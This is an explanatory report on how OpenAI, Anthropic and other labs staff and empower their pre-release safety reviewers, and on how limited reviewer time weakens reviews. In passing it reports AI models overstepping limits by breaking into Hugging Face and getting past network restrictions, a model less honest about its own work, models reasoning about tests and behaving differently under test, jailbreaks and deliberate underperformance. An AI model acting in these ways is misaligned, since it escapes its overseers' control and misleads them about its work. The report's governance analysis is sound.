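# Who reviews frontier AI models before release: reviewer availability and expertise

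## What a pre-release safety review is and what it decides

A pre-release safety review, or deployment review, is an examination of the safety evidence about an AI model before its developer puts it into use. It ends in a recommendation or a decision on whether to release the model, and on what terms. The reviewer is the person who judges the evidence. A developer can use full-time reviewers, specialists who also have other work, or outsiders who come into the company to do the review. This choice affects how much time reviewers spend on the evidence and how well they understand it.

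Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the narrow systems for which most AI risk standards were designed. Their breadth makes them harder to review. A reviewer can check how well an X-ray classifier reads X-rays, but a model that writes software, answers chemistry questions and operates a computer has no single use to check, and its abilities change with the prompts and tools a user supplies. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so a reviewer can't assume that the evidence is based on a full list of dangers.

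"Release" also covers more than a public launch. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, divides a model's life into research, when staff train and test it in sealed-off computing environments; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, when people and organisations outside the company get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A review held only before the public launch would come too late to prevent accidents in the earlier stages. In July 2026, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model that was being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

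### What the reviewer reads

Developers use several kinds of document, with names that are easy to mix up:

- A capability report (OpenAI's term is "Capabilities Report") gives test results on what the model can do in dangerous fields.
- A safeguards report describes the protections planned for a release, how well they work and how much risk remains.
- A system card is the account of a model's testing and safety that the developer publishes.
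- A risk report is a developer's assessment of the danger its models pose with protections in place, and it may cover several models at once.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

A safety case is an argument, so a reviewer can challenge each of its premises, which is harder to do with a set of test scores. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that the company will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. They do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training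 AI models safer in three key ways* points out. OpenAI's published procedure bases the release decision mainly on the capability and safeguards reports.

### From checkpoint to launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's policy on severe risks, describes that procedure in enough detail to follow one release from start to finish. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the policy (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it still used the policy's risk levels for its GPT-6.2 models that November. The policy defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI handles the many harms below that threshold elsewhere.

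The process begins with a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one moment in its training. The first step is to decide whether the release needs a review. OpenAI requires one for every frontier model it plans to release externally, and for an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) meant only for staff if it substantially advances the capability frontier. It also requires one for a change to an existing model that makes the old reports a poor fit, such as letting customers fine-tune it. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the internal group of company leaders that acts as reviewer, decides ambiguous cases.

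OpenAI next tests the model's capabilities in the three fields it tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each field has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical." A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats, compared with what they could have done using the tools of 2021. "Critical" means a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and at that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a launch. Most of the testing is automated. Each automated test has a preset score, called the indicative threshold, which signals that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. To avoid underestimating the model, evaluators test a version that almost never refuses and give it the best supporting software available. OpenAI treats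 even that result as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the same model.

The results go to SAG in the Capabilities Report, together with any observations that affect how to read them. The scores inform SAG's judgement but do not settle it, because a badly built test can produce a falsely reassuring score. SAG can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold or that it has not, or it can ask for a "deep dive". This may involve experts trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, laboratory studies, assessments by outside organisations, or any other activity SAG requests. Extra evidence can strongly affect the conclusion. In August 2026, OpenAI thought its Astra model might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reports that after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI believed the model met the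 threshold.

For a model over a threshold, staff then identify the plausible ways the harm could come about, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure each safeguard and what result it must achieve. They treat a malicious user and a misaligned model (one that causes the harm of its own accord) as separate problems. Against a malicious user, for example, OpenAI might claim that the model refuses dangerous requests and withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal. Evidence could come from experts who try to defeat these safeguards, or from public bounties for successful jailbreaks.

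The Safeguards Report matches each route to harm with its protections, and includes evidence of how well they work, an assessment of the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the information. OpenAI expects that most releases will need few new safeguards, because many carry over from earlier ones. Reusing them saves work, but the reviewer still has to ask whether a protection that worked on the last model will work on this one, because sometimes it doesn't. In the GPT-6.2 system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI disclosed that it had seen jailbreak resistance get worse and had adjusted both models' refusal boundaries in response.

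SAG weighs the two reports together with the threat model, which is OpenAI's account of how the severe harm could occur. It also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If it wants a second opinion on the evidence, it can get one from independent specialists, who may know a great deal about pathogens and little about AI. SAG can then make one of three findings:

1. It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and it recommends deployment.
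2. It requests further evaluation of how effective the safeguards are.
3. It finds the safeguards insufficient, and recommends different deployment conditions, or additional or stronger safeguards, that would be enough.

The list does not include a flat "do not release this." On paper, even the negative finding comes with a way forward, and OpenAI adds that SAG will try to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Much of the reviewer's influence therefore lies in the conditions attached to release. One common condition is to restrict who gets the model. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that OpenAI planned to offer Astra to a limited group first, with security measures that a company vice president warned might sometimes hold up legitimate work. Such conditions can be short-lived. PYMNTS's *OpenAI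 Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI restricted its most capable cybersecurity model to vetted security teams, then put models with comparable abilities on general sale two weeks later.

SAG's recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision under the oversight of a board committee. For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each tracked field and its reasons for deploying, though it may redact or summarise this information. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on training data, internal deployment, capabilities, threat modelling and safeguards. Customers are more likely to see OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which has a section called "Safety and alignment". Outsiders can use a system card to criticise a release decision, but the company has usually made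 that decision by the time they read the card.

### Evaluating, monitoring, auditing and deciding

Evaluating means producing the evidence by designing the tests, running them and writing up the results. Risk managers use the word differently, which causes some confusion. In the standard scheme that Ziosi and colleagues follow, gathering information about how likely and how serious a harm is counts as "risk analysis", and "risk evaluation" is the later judgement about whether the risk is acceptable. An AI developer's "evaluations" are therefore part of risk analysis, and risk evaluation is much closer to reviewing.

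*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of the policy, quotes the original division of labour, in which a Preparedness team ran the tests and wrote the reports, SAG reviewed them and leadership decided. Separating testing from review is useful because people who built a test are poorly placed to notice what it leaves out, but it makes the reviewers depend on the evaluators. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If a company did lose its evaluators, its reviewing group could keep all its formal powers but have very few useful reports to review.

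A reviewer has to predict how a model will behave after release, and monitoring the model in use shows whether the prediction was right. Models can behave differently in use than they did in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect them to behave best when tested. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in use, so the test was helpful for comparing models even though its results didn't accurately predict how often they would misbehave.

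Misjudging a model's capabilities can also lead to gaps in monitoring. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring system on the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The new system samples every token (the fragments of text that a model processes) and is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It requires about 20% extra computing. Developers also repeat evaluations after launch. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes timelines for testing during training, before deployment and afterwards.

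An auditor checks whether people followed the rules. OpenAI, for example, calls for third-party auditors to check its security controls regularly against recognised standards. An audit of a release might confirm that SAG received both reports and recorded its reasons. The reports could still be wrong about the model, and a reviewer is there to catch that error. An audit's result also depends on which rules the auditor applies. For models covered by the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but may define catastrophic risk differently.

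The person who decides accepts the remaining risk on the company's behalf. At OpenAI, this is the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. One person can hold more than one of these jobs, and in a small company may have to, but then nobody else checks that person's interpretation of the evidence before the decision.

### Kinds of reviewer

A dedicated reviewer's main job is reviewing. A part-time reviewer spends a limited share of working time on it. An additional duty is oversight that an employer assigns on top of someone's main job, usually without reducing their other work. The US government also calls this a "collateral duty".

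The last two arrangements can work quite differently, though people often treat them as one. Suppose a virologist reviews models every Friday, and her employer has reduced her laboratory work to four days a week. She is a part-time reviewer with protected hours. Now suppose a research director receives the same reports while still answering for all of his team's deadlines. He may log as many reviewing hours over a year as she does, but he has to take each of them from work that someone else is waiting for. When a launch and a research deadline fall in the same week, she can still spend Friday reviewing. So evidence that reviewing suffers when it is an additional duty is not, by itself, evidence against part-time reviewing.

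These labels describe how a reviewer's time is arranged. Availability is the time and attention a reviewer can give before the decision, including how soon and how continuously. Expertise is the knowledge that lets a reviewer notice a flaw in the evidence or a risk that it omits. A reviewer can have both without being independent, which means being free from pressure by the people whose work is under review and having no stake in their success. For example, a full-time reviewer with a doctorate in virology may report to the executive who wants the launch. OpenAI's principles for outside assessment treat competence and independence as separate requirements for evaluators, according to the summary in Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*.

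Authority, which is also separate, is the power to obtain information and to delay, condition or block a release. A reviewer can have part of this power without the rest. The four outside organisations named in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* will get access to model checkpoints and source code, but that access alone does not give them a say over the launch. Spending the most time with the evidence does not confer authority either. SAG reads the reports and makes recommendations, but according to OpenAI (2025), the board's Safety and Security Committee has the power to hold back a release until the company has resolved safety concerns.

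## Who reviews releases inside the laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic both use senior staff to review releases but give them different powers. OpenAI's committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), advises the chief executive. At Anthropic, a single executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), approves the risk assessment together with the chief executive. Neither company's safety policy specifies how many hours these people spend reviewing.

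### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI set up its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in December 2023, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and company policies. The group is "cross-functional", meaning its members come from different parts of the company. The Preparedness Framework calls them "OpenAI leaders", while OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of the second version, calls them "internal safety leaders". The difference matters because running a safety team is at least close to reviewing, while the head of a product team has launch dates to meet. The framework doesn't give the members' names, number or main jobs, and it has no rule against members judging safeguards that their own teams built.

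The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year. OpenAI allows reappointment so that the group keeps some knowledge and experience while new members bring fresh perspectives. Reappointment could matter a good deal, because one year is short for work that depends on remembering how earlier evidence turned out. It also reduces members' independence, because a member who wants to stay needs the approval of the person whose launches the group may have criticised.

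The chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI expects the role to rotate. The framework has no voting rule, so SAG can make a single recommendation even when its members disagree. OpenAI promises to document the reports SAG receives, SAG's decision and its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

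Reviewing releases is only part of what SAG does. Its members also:

- approve the threat models;
- consider research on dangers that OpenAI does not yet track in every release, such as models that deliberately underperform on tests;
- review proposed changes to the framework;
- recommend longer-term investments that future models will need in order to stay safe;
- oversee how the company carries out the framework, together with the head of its safety organisation.

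If a severe risk develops quickly, OpenAI can also ask SAG to process a report urgently. Members do all this in addition to their work as company leaders, and an outsider can't tell from the framework whether OpenAI reduces that other work to make room.

The range of harms SAG advises on has also grown. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, which OpenAI had moved out of the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. For each model it accepts under the newer framework, OpenAI records why the remaining risk is acceptable and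 what could later invalidate that reasoning. It draws on SAG's recommendations for this justification where they are available and appropriate.

SAG can draw on outside specialists, as the previous section described, and OpenAI has also planned a standing group of them for cybersecurity. *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg report (Coulton, December 2025), describes a "Frontier Risk Council", an advisory group that would bring experienced cyber defenders into close collaboration with the company's teams. Its members could improve the evidence that SAG reads without having any part in the decision.

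### Advice that the chief executive can do without

OpenAI's framework states explicitly that SAG has no ability to "filibuster", and leadership can decide without the group's participation. The rule is sensible because a committee of busy people could otherwise hold up a release by failing to meet. But it also removes an overstretched reviewer's main protection, which is to say that the work isn't finished. If SAG needs another week with a Safeguards Report, the chief executive can wait or go ahead. The less time SAG's members have, the more likely it is that leadership will decide before receiving their advice.

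Under the Preparedness Framework, SAG reviews the relevant reports for every release in scope. But in November 2026, OpenAI said its determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG, which adds some doubt about how often the group is involved. The newer wording could refer only to minor determinations, or it could mean that staff now settle some cases without SAG.

Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, appears to be the latest one that OpenAI has published. When it announced the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older policy "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In version 2, OpenAI promised to review the text at least once a year and said it expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level in September 2026, while the company was still rewriting the policy. Under version 2, OpenAI must halt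 further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The published text describes safeguards only for the High level, so outsiders could not learn from it what standard SAG applied to Astra.

If the disputed report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team is right, SAG would also have to gather its evidence about a model from several groups, each with other work to do. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, writes that OpenAI folded the team into other groups five months after hiring its leader from Anthropic. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, gives a similar account. Both rely on press coverage, so they add little independent support.

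The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and provides the resources for extra safeguards. The same person can therefore appoint the reviewers, decide how much safety work is resourced and overrule the reviewers' conclusions. The board is the check on that person.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit. According to the Foundation, the SSC governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including its for-profit arm, OpenAI Group PBC. The Preparedness Framework entitles the committee to see how the process works, review decisions and require reports from the leadership, but the full board holds the power to reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee's role in the framework is narrower than the power to hold back a release mentioned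 in the previous section, and the framework doesn't explain how to reconcile the two.

The known members mainly work elsewhere. Zico Kolter, the chair, is a professor (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and to the committee. Its announcement describes him as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body where he has worked on evaluating frontier models. He is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC.

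Kolter and Christiano are therefore unusually well placed to notice a weak evaluation, and their careers don't depend on OpenAI's research managers. But they are further from the evidence than SAG is. The committee can demand any report, but it has to know which ones to ask for. The framework does not require it to read the reports before each release and sets no minimum time for doing so.

The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited has its own oversight role for models in the European Union. Both that board and the SSC receive material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework.

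### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, divides the work differently. Subject specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with this feedback and decide together whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect development and deployment. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

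Unlike the members of SAG, the RSO thus shares in the final decision and can withhold approval if unconvinced. The policy gives no rule for resolving a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive. It also does not state who appoints the RSO, for how long, or who can remove them, so it is hard to know how firmly an RSO could resist a chief executive who wanted to proceed.

SAG's review is timed to releases, but Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. For releases in between, the RSO approves "relevant" decisions on the basis of existing risk assessments. The RSO also makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, presumably including which decisions count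 as relevant. If Anthropic starts using one of the covered internal models between reports, the next report discusses how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

A slower cycle gives reviewers more time for each report. According to the change log of Anthropic's policy, testing every three months had forced teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones. But with a slower cycle, a model can be in use before anyone has considered it in a full report.

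Besides approving releases, the RSO proposes changes to the policy, reviews major contracts, makes sure the policy has enough resources, and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken its rules. One person therefore helps write the rules, interprets them, applies them to a model and hears complaints about how the company applied them. As a partial safeguard, staff can take a complaint to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and a complaint about the RSO's own conduct must also reach a board member. An outside organisation checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but it does not assess whether the decisions were good.

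### A chief science officer with a second job

Anthropic has given the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to people who already had demanding jobs. In its report on the 2024 revision of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the news summary site AI Productivity said that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, was taking over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who remained chief technology officer. Anthropic was also recruiting a Head of Responsible Scaling.

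Kaplan still appears to hold the post, though the evidence from 2026 is indirect. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi lists "the CSO, CEO, board and LTBT" as having a veto over big capability advances. Where thezvi lists the CSO (chief science officer), the policy names the RSO, so thezvi seems to have treated the two as the same person.

Kaplan's appointment has clear advantages. A chief science officer can follow a technical argument about a model without needing it simplified, and probably knows which results would surprise the researchers. He can also call the head of any team and expect an answer. A newly hired compliance manager might need months to gain that standing, and might never gain it.

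Kaplan's other job, as chief science officer, creates problems of time and independence. Anthropic has not said how much of his week he spends reviewing or whether it relieved him of other duties when he became RSO. By this report's definitions, the RSO's work looks like an additional duty, though an unusually senior one. He also has a stake in the research whose results he must judge. Even if he is sincere about safety, he may find it hard to read a report on his own company's model as an outsider would.

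The dedicated Head of Responsible Scaling could make up for much of the RSO's shortage of time. A full-time head could follow the evidence from week to week and bring the RSO the few points that needed an executive's judgement, provided that the head picked the right ones. This would do little for independence if the head reported to the RSO. Version 3.4 does not mention the post, so readers cannot tell from the policy what its duties are, where it sits in the hierarchy or whether Anthropic still has it.

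Anthropic (2026), a page that records the policy's history, offers a little evidence on how the arrangement worked in its first year, before Kaplan took over. It includes the company's own review of that year, which found that Anthropic had finished its most recent evaluations three days late. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, such as prompting it to reason step by step, and leaving these out can make a model look less capable than it is. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The review doesn't connect them to the RSO's workload, so they don't show that a full-time officer would have done better. A reviewer would have to read the test methods to find the missing techniques, because the final score doesn't show that they were left out.

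Reviewing has since come to depend more on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An ambiguous test result can take hours longer to review than a clear one, because the reviewer may have to go back through the evidence and question the people who gathered it. A chief science officer may not have that time.

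### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Ordinarily, Anthropic's board and the LTBT learn of the decision after the chief executive and the RSO have made it. They must explicitly approve a decision to go ahead if it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's own models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This extra check is sensible because a company can make that argument however dangerous its own model is, as long as its competitors have dangerous models too.

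In April 2026, the trustees gained further powers to require an external review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers. The company must also brief them regularly. They have less control over the policy itself. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. The board doesn't need the trust's consent, so it could approve a change despite the trust's objection.

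Like the SSC, the LTBT began with people who had demanding jobs elsewhere. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, lists the five original trustees, who may not be the current ones. Four ran large organisations: Jason Matheny (the RAND Corporation, a research institute), Kanika Bahl (the charity Evidence Action), Neil Buddy Shah (the Clinton Health Access Initiative) and Zach Robinson (Effective Ventures US, as interim chief). The fifth, Paul Christiano, founded the Alignment Research Center and is now on OpenAI's committee. Only Christiano's main job was in AI safety research. The others had experience of running institutions, which helps more in judging a company's conduct than in judging whether a test of a model's ability to do research is a good one.

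The trust's power to call in external reviewers could make up for this. Anthropic must hold such a review without a request from the trustees in one case, when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public version. Any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can declare the redactions significant enough to require the review. External reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the trustees, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, by which time the executives may already have made their decision.

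These provisions may soon be in use. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item from 19 November, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before its IPO. The item is weak evidence because it is AI-written and based on the original article's headline and introduction. It also does not establish which part of the policy Anthropic activated.

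Opinions differ on how much these checks can bind the company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, notes that the first version of the policy, from 2023, already committed Anthropic to appointing an RSO. That version also committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. This made part of the reviewer's job fairly mechanical, because the company had to stop if the model crossed the line and the protections weren't ready. The current policy relies more on strong arguments and on weighing risks against benefits. In thezvi's view, this makes trust its central principle, since Anthropic can change the contents at any time. I think he has a point about the RSO in particular, who now has to use judgement where a fixed rule used to apply.

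### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large developers described their reviewers more briefly in their 2025 frameworks, which they may since have changed. Google DeepMind named three bodies that could review and approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework joined them with "and/or", so it was unclear which had to agree. Microsoft sent a recommendation, with test results from before and after safeguards were applied, to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme. They or their delegates made the final decision.

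Meta let senior leaders decide whether to approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. xAI provided for "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks, a role closer to managing risks than to reviewing other people's evidence about them.

Microsoft and OpenAI once shared a Deployment Safety Board, whose approval either company needed before releasing a sufficiently powerful model. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine containing GPT-4 in India in 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. If his account is right, the board had the formal power to block a release but no way to ensure that the companies sought its approval first.

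### What companies leave out of their frameworks

AI companies often leave gaps in how they describe their reviewers. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, which means that at least seven of the twelve companies scored zero. Seven companies also scored 0% on internal audit.

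These scores apply to documents, and practice may be better or worse. A company with an experienced risk officer would score zero if its framework never mentioned the post. Another company's framework could describe an impressive post whose holder has little time for it. Whether Anthropic's RSO counts depends on how strictly "dedicated" is read, because an executive fills the post, but the last person confirmed in it was also the company's chief science officer.

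The table shows the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic. "Not stated" means the company's safety policy does not give the information. There is no column for hours because neither policy gives them for any of these people.

| Body | Main job of members | Term | Who appoints | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders; individual jobs not stated | One year, renewable | Chief executive or delegate | Recommends; cannot block a release |
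| OpenAI: chief executive or delegate | Running the company | Not stated | Not stated | Makes the final decision and accepts remaining risk |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Chair is a professor; another member is a government adviser | Not stated | Not stated | Reviews decisions and requires reports; the full board may reverse a decision |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief science officer, at the last confirmed appointment | Not stated | Not stated | Approves risk assessments and releases with the chief executive |
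| Anthropic: board | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Must approve reports that rely heavily on marginal risk; approves policy changes |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | First trustees mostly ran outside organisations | Not stated | Not stated | Must approve the same reports; can require external review and approves the reviewers |

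## How much time and attention reviewers can give

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic published how many hours their reviewers spend on a release, hours alone would be a poor guide to availability, which has four parts:

- hours before the decision, meaning the time a reviewer spends on the evidence while it can still change the outcome;
- delay before starting, meaning how long the finished reports wait before the reviewer opens them;
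- continuity across releases, meaning whether the same person also reviewed the earlier models;
- freedom from competing demands, meaning whether other work can claim the reviewer's time or attention during the review.

A reviewer can have protected hours and still have no time to read the reports before the company decides. The virologist from the first section reviews models every Friday, and her employer has cut her laboratory work to match. But if the reports arrive on a Friday evening and the company decides the following Thursday, she will not have read them. The research director, who has no protected hours, might open them that same evening and spend three hours on them over the weekend, though he would be tired.

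Outside assessors can have plenty of time to review models, but only for a short period. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They may spend weeks on the evidence, but unless OpenAI extends the arrangement, they will be gone when a later model comes up for review.

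Keeping the same reviewers from one model to the next helps because a model's results are easier to interpret next to its predecessor's. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in an interview quoted by thezvi that the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to push ahead with a task without asking permission. Someone who had reviewed GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier would already know its results, while a newcomer would have to read both sets of reports.

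Competing demands can also make a reviewer's remaining time less useful. A safety case may rest on a dozen premises, and a reviewer who reads it in ten-minute gaps between meetings may check each one without noticing that two of them conflict.

### An invented example of overload

In a hypothetical example, a company has eight part-time reviewers who each give three hours a week, or 24 hours in total. It releases two models a month, and a proper review of each takes 60 person-hours, so it needs 120 hours of review a month, or about 27.7 a week. The company is short by 3.7 hours a week, which is less than half an hour per reviewer.

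If launch dates can move, unfinished work piles up. After a year the backlog is 192 hours, or just over three full reviews, and a new set of reports waits eight weeks before anyone starts on it. The wait is bad for the company but easy to notice. Product managers will complain, which gives the company a reason to hire more reviewers or release fewer models.

If launch dates are fixed, no queue forms, but reviews get shorter. The eight reviewers have 104 hours a month for two releases, so each review gets 52 hours instead of 60. The overload isn't visible in the launch calendar, because every model still launches on time with a completed review.

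When a review loses eight hours in total, the reviewers can't cut every part of the work equally. If each of the eight reviewers needs five hours to read the reports, reading takes 40 hours however long the whole review lasts. The 13% cut in total time therefore comes entirely out of checking test methods, questioning the evaluators and arguing about the conclusion, which are the parts of the review most likely to find a mistake. The time left for them falls by 40%, from 20 hours to 12.

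A ninth reviewer would add 6.5 hours per release but spend five of them reading, leaving only 1.5 more hours for checking. Asking each of the existing eight reviewers for another 28 minutes a week would restore the full 20 hours. A ninth reviewer could still be worth adding, but mainly for knowledge the others lack.

Monthly averages can also hide a much worse shortage of time. If both launches fall in the same fortnight, the reviewers have 48 hours for 120 hours of work. That isn't enough for all of them to read both sets of reports, which would take 80 hours. Spare time two weeks earlier helps little, because the reports didn't exist yet.

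At real companies, release dates fall somewhere between fixed and movable. On paper, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less power to delay a release than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, because the group only advises, while a release needs the officer's approval.

### How much time OpenAI and Anthropic allow

The public figures cover how long evaluators get to test a model and produce evidence, not how long reviewers spend reading that evidence. Testing time still matters to reviewers, because a late report shortens their review and a rushed one gives them more to question.

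In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The Financial Times, which had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, also reported that OpenAI was devoting fewer resources to reducing risks, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

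Eight sources is a good number for a report of this kind, though they were anonymous. The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change, because by 2025 companies were often updating models without fully retraining them, and an update should need less testing than a new model. Even so, a few days are probably not enough for slower methods, such as having specialists spend weeks trying to draw out dangerous behaviour.

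Johannes Heidecke, whom The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes as OpenAI's chief of preparedness, responded that automation had allowed the company to strike "a good balance." Automation can speed up testing, since a computer can run thousands of questions overnight, but it doesn't necessarily give reviewers more time. If the company brings the launch forward by as much time as automated testing saves, reviewers gain none. They may also have more results to interpret, unless they use AI tools to help with the reading.

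Both companies slowed down in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside systems. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because, in Jain's words, it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). GPT-6 Astra was then less than a month old. In thezvi's view the release cycle had become too fast. This would matter to reviewers because if a company releases a major model every month and its reviewers spend three weeks on each, they have one week left for everything else.

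OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its researchers had found, and hoped to train further models from the same base. The decision may have given reviewers a longer gap before the next release, though it gave them no more time with the withdrawn version.

OpenAI's other pause is also hard to count as reviewing time. On 20 September a model in training got past the company's network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IThome (2026), a Chinese technology news site. Reviewers could have caught up on finished reports during those days, but they could not have received new test results for the paused models, and some were probably busy with the incident.

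Meanwhile, the amount of reviewing has grown. Besides the reviews at each stage of a model's life, OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its September guidelines call for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, who are presumably already busy. OpenAI concedes that its new requirements slow releases, but slower releases help reviewers only if the work per release grows more slowly than the time available. In the invented example, if the company halved its launches to one a month and each review doubled to 120 hours, its reviewers would be as overloaded as before.

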